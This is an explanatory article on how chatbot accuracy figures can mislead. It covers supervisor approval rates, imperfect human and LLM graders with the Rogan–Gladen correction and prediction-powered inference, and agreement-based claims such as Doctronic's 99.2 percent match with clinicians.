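A deployer can report a thumbs-up rate as a measure of how pleased respondents were. But the 88 percent positive feedback in a trial of Canada's AI Answers, for example, is not a second estimate of the chatbot's accuracy.

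Feedback is more useful for finding individual mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked language models to improve answers that had received negative feedback in real conversations, using 1,000 pieces of feedback. The larger of two models fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. An LLM judge often failed to prefer the answer that had fixed the problem, so users had noticed things that an automated grader would miss. The exact percentages are doubtful, because another language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24).

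Before that test, the researchers had also used a language model to remove feedback that reflected only one user's preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe, which left only 48 percent of the feedback. A deployer that counted every complaint as an error would therefore mark many answers wrong that were fine for other users. Deployers should use complaints to find faults, and estimate accuracy from a random sample.

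### When some answers get a lighter check

A deployer can check every answer and still get a misleading figure if an expert checks some answers and others get only a quick look. In medicine, differential verification means that different patients get different reference standards. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether people who can straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten the elbow were supposed to have an X-ray. The others were supposed to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later, and returned for an X-ray only if their replies raised concern.

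The original researchers combined the results as if a phone call were as accurate as an X-ray. But 181 patients who could straighten the elbow had an X-ray, contrary to the plan, and de Groot's team used their results to estimate what X-rays for everyone would have shown. Among patients who could straighten the elbow, the estimated share without a fracture was lower than the original study had reported, and below the 97 percent that doctors wanted.

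Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which the measured accuracy depended on whether patients who got only the lighter check were counted. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test, and the other 74 showed no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up. The scan's all-clear was right for 91 percent of the patients who had the definitive test, and for 96 percent of all 131 if the 74 are counted as free of clots. The researchers thought the true value lay between the two, probably closer to 96 percent.

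For a chatbot, suppose 88 percent of 1,000 answers are correct. Experts grade a random 300 and catch every mistake. Junior staff skim the other 700, pass all the correct answers and catch half of the mistakes:

| | Answers | Truly correct | Marked correct | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 300 | 264 | 264 | 88% |
| Quick check | 700 | 616 | 658 | 94% |
| Combined | 1,000 | 880 | 922 | 92% |

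De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each reference standard. Here, readers would see 88 percent for the answers graded by experts and 94 percent for those junior staff skimmed, instead of 92 percent for both together. Because answers were assigned to graders at random, readers could also conclude from the 6-point gap that the quick check is more lenient. If the deployer had sent the hardest answers to the experts, the gap could be due to the difficulty of the answers, the leniency of the check or both. The deployer could then measure the leniency by having experts regrade a random sample of the answers that junior staff had skimmed.

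Two checks can also use different standards of correctness. In studies of appendicitis, a laboratory can find a few inflamed cells in a patient who would have recovered without surgery, while a doctor who waits would call that patient healthy. An expert may likewise fail an answer for leaving out an exemption, even though a follow-up call shows that the user claimed the right benefit. Both results are useful, but they measure different things, so their average is hard to interpret.

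The 96.7 percent accuracy reported for the third trial of Canada's AI Answers combines results from two kinds of check. Software graded 174 of the 1,155 answers. If it wrongly passed a tenth of those 174, the reported figure would be about 1.5 points too high. GOV.UK Chat's reported 90 percent may have a similar problem.

### Caddy's 80 percent

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, uses a tool called Caddy to help its advisers answer clients' questions. An adviser types in a question, Caddy drafts a reply from trusted websites, and a supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser uses it. The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helped to develop the tool. According to i.AI's page *Caddy*, 80 percent of the drafts in a trial were good enough to go to advisers without revisions. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service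 AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls.

Supervisors reviewed every draft, so partial verification should not have affected the trial. The questions also came from real clients, unlike those in many test sets. The trial was randomised, but this does not strengthen the 80 percent figure, because advisers in the control group worked without Caddy and had no drafts for a supervisor to approve. The trial used that group to compare advisers' confidence and how often they said they had resolved the client's problem.

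Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* treats approval as accuracy when it says Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". In the process it describes, supervisors clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and could add context to a draft they approved, so "supervisor-approved" may include drafts that i.AI would count as revised.

An approval shows that a supervisor who knows the subject read the draft and was willing to let an adviser use it, but not that the supervisor looked up the rule. The Stanford account describes supervisors as overburdened, and Caddy was meant to relieve them. Drafting an answer, getting it approved and returning it took about four minutes in total, which leaves little time to compare a complicated benefits answer with the guidance. Supervisors also saw Caddy's answer before forming their own, which makes an omission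 easy to overlook.

An experiment with doctors suggests how many mistakes can get past a reviewer. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. Supervisors at Citizens Advice may be better or worse than the doctors at catching mistakes.

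If supervisors missed errors at a similar rate, the tool's accuracy could be much lower than its 80 percent approval rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 drafts are correct. Supervisors approve 680 of those without changes, along with 120 (40 percent) of the 300 wrong ones. They have then approved 80 percent of the drafts, though only 70 percent are correct.

The true accuracy could also be above 80 percent, because supervisors revise correct drafts too. If 900 drafts were correct, supervisors might reword 120 of them and approve 20 of the 100 wrong ones, which also makes 800 approvals. The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that when the British debt charity tested AI-drafted letters to clients, over 45 percent needed no changes and another 47 percent needed only minimal edits. Counting only the unrevised letters would therefore give the tool a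 score of about 45 percent, while including those that needed a few minutes' work would give it about 92 percent.

Approval also depends on how people work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that clinicians at a large New York health system used 19.4 percent of AI drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply, so the low rate doesn't mean that four in five drafts were wrong.

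Caddy's approval figures may become harder to interpret as its use changes. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended supervisor review as vital but said automation was planned for consistently correct responses. A later i.AI page, *Building better frontline services*, describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed". If supervisors now see only the doubtful drafts, their approval rate could fall even as Caddy improves. The page also gives a "90% approval rating from advisers", but this may measure how much advisers like the tool and can't be compared with the 80 percent from supervisors.

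The Stanford account also mentions plans for a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and perhaps a chatbot for clients based on it. A mistake one busy supervisor missed could then reach every client who asks the same question. Before adding an answer to the bank, Citizens Advice could give the question to a second specialist who hasn't seen Caddy's draft and has time to look up the rules. It could also do this for a random sample of all Caddy's answers, including those no supervisor saw, to estimate accuracy instead of an approval rate.

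## What if the grader makes mistakes?

Graders fail some correct answers, which lowers the reported figure, and pass some wrong ones, which raises it. A deployer that knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake can use the reported figure to estimate the chatbot's true accuracy. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

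### From the reported figure to true accuracy

Let θ be the chatbot's true accuracy, p the share of answers that the grader marks correct, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total and pass at the rate q1. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − θ and pass at the rate 1 − q0. Together they give the reported figure:

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

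Multiplying out the brackets gives p = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q1 + q0 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 60 percent passes 90 percent of a chatbot's answers:

θ = (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.58 = 0.86

For 1,000 answers, the counts are:

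| | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 845 | 55 | 900 |
| Grader fails | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 862 | 138 | 1,000 |

The headline figure is almost 4 points too high, because the grader passed 55 wrong answers and failed only 17 correct ones. A specificity of 60 percent is plausible for a careful professional, since the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught 55 to 65 percent of the faulty AI drafts.

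Statisticians call the denominator, q1 + q0 − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as correct ones. When it is 0, the reported figure contains no information about accuracy. The formula can give impossible results, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The grader in the example would pass only 98 percent of answers even if all were correct, so a reported figure of 99 percent would give an estimated accuracy above 100 percent. Such a result means that either chance produced the excess or the assumed error rates are wrong.

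In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a real chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them, so the reported figure contained no information. The LLM judge often noticed such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the developers had never connected its scores to the final check, which failed a conversation only if it crashed or broke one of a few fixed rules. A deployer should therefore measure the error rates of the whole grading process, including the step that turns a judge's comments into a pass or a fail.

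### Strict and lenient graders

A strict grader can make the headline figure too low. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on real questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with the National Fire Agency's official replies as the reference standard. GPT-4o graded the answers, and two of the researchers checked its marks on answers that GPT-4o had itself written:

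| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge passed 62 percent of the answers, and the humans passed 72 percent. The judge failed 97 percent of the answers the humans failed (its specificity) but passed only 85 percent of the answers they passed (its sensitivity), partly because it failed answers that were true but not detailed enough.

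Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found the opposite problem when 14 language models judged AI-written feedback on students' faulty computer programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still be right about 91 percent of the time. A deployer that measured only how often its judge was right could easily miss the problem.

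The table shows the headline figure that each kind of grader would produce, on average, for chatbots of different accuracy:

| True accuracy | Grader in the example (98% / 60%) | Lenient judge (96% / 25%) | Strict judge (85% / 97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% | 92% | 69% |
| 90% | 92% | 94% | 77% |
| 100% | 98% | 96% | 85% |

*Sensitivity and specificity in brackets.*

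With the lenient judge, a chatbot that is wrong three times in ten has a reported accuracy of 90 percent, and raising its true accuracy by 20 points raises the reported figure by only 4. With the strict judge, even a perfect chatbot scores 85 percent.

For any imperfect grader that does better than chance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw figure is too high when true accuracy is below (1 − q0) ÷ (2 − q0 − q1) and too low when it is above. This break-even point is about 95 percent for both the grader in the example and the lenient judge. It is about 18 percent for the strict judge, which would therefore understate the accuracy of almost any chatbot that a deployer would release.

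### Why the few wrong answers matter most

To measure a grader's error rates, a deployer has experts mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. Suppose experts mark 145 randomly chosen answers and find 125 correct and 20 wrong, and the grader caught 12 of the 20. The grader's estimated specificity is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 39 to 78 percent. The chatbot's true accuracy would be 78 percent at the low end of that interval and about 90 percent at the high end, so the headline figure of 90 percent could be 12 points too high or about right, even before the deployer allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity.

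A one-point error in the sensitivity changes the result by 1.5 points, and a one-point error in the specificity changes it by 0.2. But 125 correct answers are enough to estimate the sensitivity to within 2 or 3 points, while 20 wrong ones leave the specificity uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. Estimating the specificity gets harder as chatbots improve. If a chatbot is right 98 percent of the time, experts have to mark about 1,000 random answers to find 20 wrong ones.

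Edwards and her co-authors give a medical example of the same shortage. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that measured the test's error rates included 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it, and the test was wrong about one of the 32. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with any true share from zero to nearly 10 percent.

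Lee and colleagues derive the mix of correct and wrong answers that gives the most precise correction. For the grader in the example, that mix is about one wrong answer for every two correct ones, whereas a random sample contains one for every six. A deployer can't tell which answers are wrong until experts have marked them, but it can send the experts more of the answers that the grader marked wrong. It then has to weight the results to account for the uneven sampling, or the grader will seem to catch more errors than it does.

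### Two corrections compared

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction in simulations with a grader that had 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. Each simulated study had 1,000 answers marked by the grader and 200 marked by both the grader and experts. Over 10,000 repetitions, a standard 95 percent interval around the raw figure almost never contained the true accuracy, except when the true accuracy was near the break-even point. The corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

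They also asked whether a deployer would do better to ignore the grader and use only the experts' marks. For a chatbot with 90 percent accuracy, their formula implies that the grader would have to judge roughly 93 percent of both the correct and the wrong answers accurately before the corrected estimate became more precise than one based on the experts' marks alone. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was accurate enough to improve on the human marks alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set of comparisons.

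In a newer method, prediction-powered inference, the deployer calculates how much the grader overrates the answers that experts have also marked, and subtracts that amount from the grader's pass rate for all answers. If the grader passes 90 percent of the answers marked by both and the experts pass 86 percent, the deployer subtracts 4 percentage points. A tuned version gives the grader's marks less weight when they predict the experts' marks poorly.

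Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. Applying their formulas to the grader in the example, with 145 answers marked by experts and a very large number marked by the grader alone, gives these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
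|---|---|
| Experts' marks only | ±5.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±4.2 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the grader. The differences grow when the grader is weak. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60 percent, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method. On real data about which of two chatbots people preferred, the tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless.

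Prediction-powered inference can also mislead, because it assumes that the experts' sample resembles the answers the deployer wants to judge. Suppose the sample comes from harder questions, which the chatbot gets right only 60 percent of the time. The grader in the example would pass about 75 percent of those answers, overstating accuracy by 15 points. Subtracting those 15 points from the headline figure of 90 percent gives 75 percent, although the true accuracy is 86. Rogan–Gladen would still give 86, because it takes only the grader's two error rates from the sample. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays unbiased in such cases if those rates are the same on both sets of answers.

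That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. Gemma 3 was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But one judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers), and its raw marks put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models with a single shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The tuned method, with separate expert marks for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true lead.

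Fiedler shows that when a grader's error rates are measured on one model and applied to another, the resulting bias is proportional to 1 ÷ J. He recommends that evaluators publish sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when J is low. A deployer that changes the model behind its chatbot, as the Government Digital Service apparently did between its two pilots, should measure its grader's error rates again. It should measure them on the chatbot's own answers, not on material written by staff. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer for solutions written by people, but not for those written by language models.

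Some researchers publish raw and corrected figures side by side. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, and estimated the model's sensitivity at 87.1 percent and its specificity at 96.8 percent. Readers could compare the two sets of figures to check that the correction didn't change the main conclusions.

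### How LLM judges err

LLM judges tend to favour long answers, even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate. They also favour their own outputs, and an answer's tone can affect their marks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) collects evidence for these biases and notes that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges too. If a deployer makes its chatbot's answers longer and adds more headings and links, its reported accuracy could therefore rise even if the answers are no more accurate.

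Stronger judges are less biased but still make such mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a score for how easily meaningless padding swayed a judge was 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the stronger ones. One of the stronger models still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. This order effect matters when a deployer compares two versions of its chatbot side by side, but not when the judge marks answers one at a time.

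Judges also tend to accept answers they should reject. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the three best judges were wrong answers marked correct. Adding more judges helps only a little. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their 14 models, it caught 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31 percent, while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid feedback.

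Errors that the chatbot and the judge share are the hardest to detect. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, warn that models from the same family have the same training data and gaps in knowledge. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges, 36 did not test for bias and 13 had no human experts check the judge.

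### How well LLM judges match experts

Agreement between LLM judges and experts depends heavily on the task. Li and colleagues found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured clinical documents but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Physicians agreed with each other no better on the complex reasoning tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, judges and experts decided whether answers met specific criteria. The best judge also agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60 compared with 0.59.

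*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate the safety of chatbots' replies about cancer treatment. The model's overall rating matched the final human rating in 73 percent of 88 trial conversations. The two human raters agreed in 57 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion.

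Completeness seems especially difficult to judge. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could tell medical answers that clinicians had marked complete from ones they had marked incomplete. The models' AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5. Even when judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only a quarter of the time. The newest judge tested was GPT-5 Mini, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. But a deployer like the Government Digital Service, which fails answers that cover only part of a question, needs evidence that its judge can spot omissions.

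One set of results in the same study looked much better, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. The researchers excluded it because another language model had produced the reference marks by applying the clinicians' criteria, so the test partly measured agreement between language models.

When GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to a Polish exam for members of the board that hears procurement appeals, it gave every answer a higher mark than the official examiners did. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), it largely overlooked the legal weaknesses that the examiners listed, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct analysis.

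High agreement with humans isn't enough to show that a judge's figures are sound. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges in "almost perfect" agreement with humans could still produce many false findings that one system was better than another. Small errors in the same direction add up across thousands of answers, while random ones mostly cancel out.

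### Human graders

The same formula applies to human graders, and their error rates can be as high. If Canada's national auditor was right about the sample of business-tax calls, the Canada Revenue Agency's evaluators caught none of the incomplete answers, so their specificity for completeness was zero.

Experts can also disagree widely about how serious a fault is. In the German study, reviewers marked solutions without knowing who had written them, and the highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average, a gap of several grades. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points and three LLM judges gave between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that it left out the decisive legal provision. Claude flagged the same omission but still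 gave 5.5. The LLM judges agreed more closely with each other, but this doesn't show that their marks were right.

Hiding the source of each answer from graders (blinding) prevents some errors. Graders who know that an answer comes from their own organisation's chatbot, or from the new version that colleagues hope to release, may grade it more leniently. A deployer can remove labels that identify the source and mix in answers from older versions, other chatbots and human advisers. Graders can also write down the main points of a correct answer before they read the chatbot's, so that a fluent reply doesn't influence what they look for.

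A grader's fatigue can make a chatbot seem to improve. Suppose 14 percent of each version's answers are wrong, and the grader catches 80 percent of wrong answers in the morning but 50 percent in the afternoon. If the grader marks the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one will seem about 4 points more accurate (0.30 × 14). Mixing the two versions' answers in random order spreads the effect over both. The deployer can also measure the effect by inserting answers with known errors throughout the day and counting how many the grader catches, provided these errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

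### When no grader can be trusted

Sometimes nobody is sure which answers are correct, for example because specialists disagree about the law. When medical researchers have no reliable reference standard, they use latent-class models, which treat the truth as unknown and estimate it together with the error rates of several imperfect tests. Hui and Walter published the best-known version in 1980.

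Their method needs two graders and two groups of answers with different true accuracy, such as answers to tax questions and answers to passport questions. Both graders mark every answer. In each group, the deployer counts how many answers both graders passed, how many only the first passed and how many only the second passed. The number that both failed follows from the other three, so the two groups provide six independent numbers. The deployer can use these to solve for six unknowns: the chatbot's accuracy in each group, and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.

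The method assumes that each grader has the same error rates in both groups. It also assumes that the graders make mistakes independently, so that if one passes a wrong answer, the other is no more likely to pass it. If the second assumption fails, the result can be badly wrong. For example, a chatbot might be right on 90 percent of passport questions and 70 percent of tax questions, while both graders pass every correct answer and the same half of the wrong ones. Because the graders never disagree, the method would estimate that both are perfect and that the chatbot's accuracy is 95 percent on passports and 85 percent on tax.

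Two LLM judges are therefore a poor choice for this method. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, votes by copies of the same judge had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. An LLM judge and a specialist who looks up the rules independently are more likely to make different mistakes, unless both rely on the same incomplete web page.

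## What did one company's 99.2 percent match with doctors show?

Doctronic is an American company whose chatbot asks people about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses and treatments. The chat is free, and users can pay $39 to see a clinician by video afterward. In July 2025 the company released a study in which the chatbot's treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2 percent of visits. It later cited the study as evidence of "accuracy" when it asked Utah to let its software renew prescriptions. The 99.2 percent is a rate of agreement between the chatbot and the clinicians, and several features of the study made agreement easy to reach.

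### The 500 visits

Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, examined 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with a medical history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, compared the two:

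| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Treatment plans compatible | 496 of 500 (99.2%) |
| One of the AI's top four diagnoses matches the clinician's | 477 of 500 (95.4%) |
| First diagnoses match | 405 of 500 (81%) |
| Similarity of the two notes | 6.1 out of 10 on average |

The judge's instructions define a similarity of 4 to 6 as "moderate differences" in emphasis, phrasing or the symptoms included. The 6.1 and the 99.2 percent describe the same 500 pairs of notes, but seen separately they would give very different impressions.

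The study was better than many in some ways. It used real patients, and because their visits were consecutive, the researchers could not pick flattering ones. They published the judge's instructions word for word, along with four pairs of notes, and disclosed that all eight of them own shares in Doctronic. They also wrote that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". Outsiders could not have found most of the problems described below without this openness. But the researchers also claimed that Doctronic can produce "an accurate diagnosis and a safe treatment plan in virtually all cases", which a study of agreement can't establish.

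The researchers excluded visits with incomplete transcripts and did not say how many there were. Some of those patients may have given up because the chatbot misunderstood them. The study also left out everyone who used the free chat and never saw a clinician, although those users depend most on the AI being right. The judge rated only 3 percent of the cases as highly complex, so the results provide little evidence about difficult patients.

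### Clinicians who had read the AI's notes

The clinicians received the AI's note before they saw the patient and could use it in their own notes. This creates incorporation bias, which occurs when the result being tested has influenced the reference standard. Here, the AI had helped shape the clinician's plan, which was the standard for judging the AI's plan.

In one of the published cases, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI ranked a viral infection first and strep throat third, and recommended a strep test, with amoxicillin if it was positive. The clinician diagnosed strep throat. Under "Plan", the clinician wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient" and named no drug. "Intake" almost certainly means the AI's note, so the judge compared the AI's plan with a reference to that same plan and marked the two as compatible.

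Hayat and colleagues report that a typical pair of notes shared fewer than 9 percent of their words. This low overlap doesn't show that the clinicians worked independently, because they could rely heavily on a note by referring to it. In all four published cases, they wrote "See intake" instead of repeating the patient's history.

The clinicians often put a different diagnosis first, so they did not simply copy the AI, but it is unknown how much its notes influenced them. Suppose clinicians who hadn't seen the notes would have agreed with 80 of 100 plans. If reading the notes leads them to adopt the AI's plan in half of the other 20 cases, agreement rises to 90 percent. Some of those changes may be improvements, because the AI can remind a clinician of something, but agreement also rises when the AI leads a clinician into a mistake. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend testing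 clinicians who have not seen the AI's note.

### What counted as a match

The judge's instructions set a low bar for compatible treatment plans. Two plans could match if they used different drugs of a similar class, if only one called for a test before treatment, or if one contained everything in the other plus more. A single phrase could also match a long plan that took a similar approach.

These rules favour a system that writes long plans with a branch for each possible diagnosis. For a 66-year-old woman with a white coating on her throat, the AI recommended an antifungal drug if she had thrush, penicillin if she had strep throat, and ibuprofen for the pain. The clinician prescribed the antifungal, and the judge marked the plans as compatible. The judge would probably have done the same if the clinician had prescribed penicillin.

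The rules for matching diagnoses were broad too. "Leg swelling" counted as a match for "deep vein thrombosis", a blood clot that needs urgent treatment, although most swollen legs have other causes. The published instructions for comparing treatment plans mention neither guidelines nor safety, even though the paper describes the matching plans as "guideline-concordant" and lists safety among the things the judge assessed.

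The judge did not always follow its instructions, and at least one of its mistakes seems to have counted against Doctronic. For a 34-year-old man who had trouble swallowing, both notes recommended an endoscopy and a daily acid-reducing drug, and the AI's note added blood tests and scans. The two should have matched under the rule about longer plans, but the judge marked them as incompatible. People checked a random selection of pairs while the team was developing the instructions, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs they checked or how often the judge was wrong.

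Doctronic could easily measure the judge's leniency by pairing each AI plan with a clinician's plan for a different patient who had a similar complaint but needed different treatment. If the judge rated most of those pairs compatible, the 99.2 percent figure for the real pairs would be weak evidence that the AI's plans agreed with the clinicians'.

### K Health's 56.8 percent

A study of another company's system found a much lower rate of agreement. Patients at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, answered questions from K Health's AI before video visits, and the system recommended prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. Hayat and colleagues report that its recommendations agreed with the clinician's in 56.8 percent of 461 adult visits.

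Much of the 42-point gap could come from the definition of a match. Suppose two plans match only if they agree on the prescription, the tests and the referral. If they agree on each 83 percent of the time, independently, all three match in 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 57 percent of visits. Under this rule, the patient with thrush would count as a mismatch because the AI recommended a throat swab and a blood sugar test that the clinician did not order. Doctronic's own results are 18 points lower for matching first diagnoses than for compatible plans.

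The definition may not explain the whole gap, because the K Health study covered only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, and its AI was not a large language model. Separating these causes would require applying the same definition to both sets of visits.

The K Health study also shows that low agreement doesn't imply poor advice. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1 percent of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1 percent. If the reviewers were right, the AI did better in some of the cases where it disagreed with the clinicians, and a system that agreed with them more often could have given worse advice.

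### Reviewing only the disagreements

Doctronic's researchers had a physician review the pairs whose first diagnoses disagreed. The physician knew which note came from the AI, because the AI's style was easy to recognise. The paper reports 97 disagreements, although 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95, and it does not explain the difference.

| Physician's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 |
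| AI's note better | 35 |
| Impossible to say | 17 |
| Clinician's note better | 9 |

Some of these verdicts are plausible. In one case, a 42-year-old woman had severe pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI recommended tests for kidney stones and a kidney infection, while the clinician recommended ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms. The reviewing physician preferred the AI's note.

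A discrepant review like this one can find mistakes that one source made alone but not those that both made, because nobody looks at the cases where they agree. In this invented example, an AI and a doctor assess 1,000 patients, and a perfect reviewer then settles every disagreement:

| | Patients | Compared with the doctor | After discrepant review | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 780 | AI right | AI right | AI right |
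| Only the AI right | 70 | AI wrong | AI right | AI right |
| Only the doctor right | 90 | AI wrong | AI wrong | AI wrong |
| Both make the same mistake | 60 | AI right | AI right | AI wrong |
| AI's apparent accuracy | | 84% | 91% | 85% |

The review correctly credits the AI with 70 answers but still counts the 60 shared mistakes as correct, so the final figure is 6 points too high. The procedure can only raise the AI's score, because the reviewer can change only the disagreements, which already count against the AI. Even settling the 160 disagreements by coin toss would raise the score from 84 to about 92 percent.

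Incorporation bias makes this worse. If reading the AI's notes had led the doctors to repeat 30 of the 90 mistakes that only the AI made, those 30 would become shared mistakes, which the reviewer never sees. The AI's score after review would rise to 94 percent, while its true accuracy would stay at 85 percent.

A reviewer can fix the problem by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example, checking 100 of the 840 agreements would reveal about seven shared mistakes, enough to show that not all the agreements are correct.

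The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed both problems in its 2007 statistical guidance on studies of diagnostic tests. It told manufacturers not to use results revised by discrepant review (which it calls discrepant resolution) to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement. When a study compares a new test with something other than a reference standard, the FDA recommends reporting "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, with separate rates for cases that are positive by the comparison method and cases that are negative.

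Hayat and colleagues did not calculate a revised accuracy figure, and the physician reviewed none of the matching diagnoses. A reader could easily turn 81 percent into 98 percent by counting the AI as wrong only in the 9 cases where the physician preferred the clinician's note, but that assumes all the matching diagnoses were correct. The AI's note was better in 36.1 percent of the disagreements, or only 7 percent of all visits.

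### From urgent care to prescription renewals

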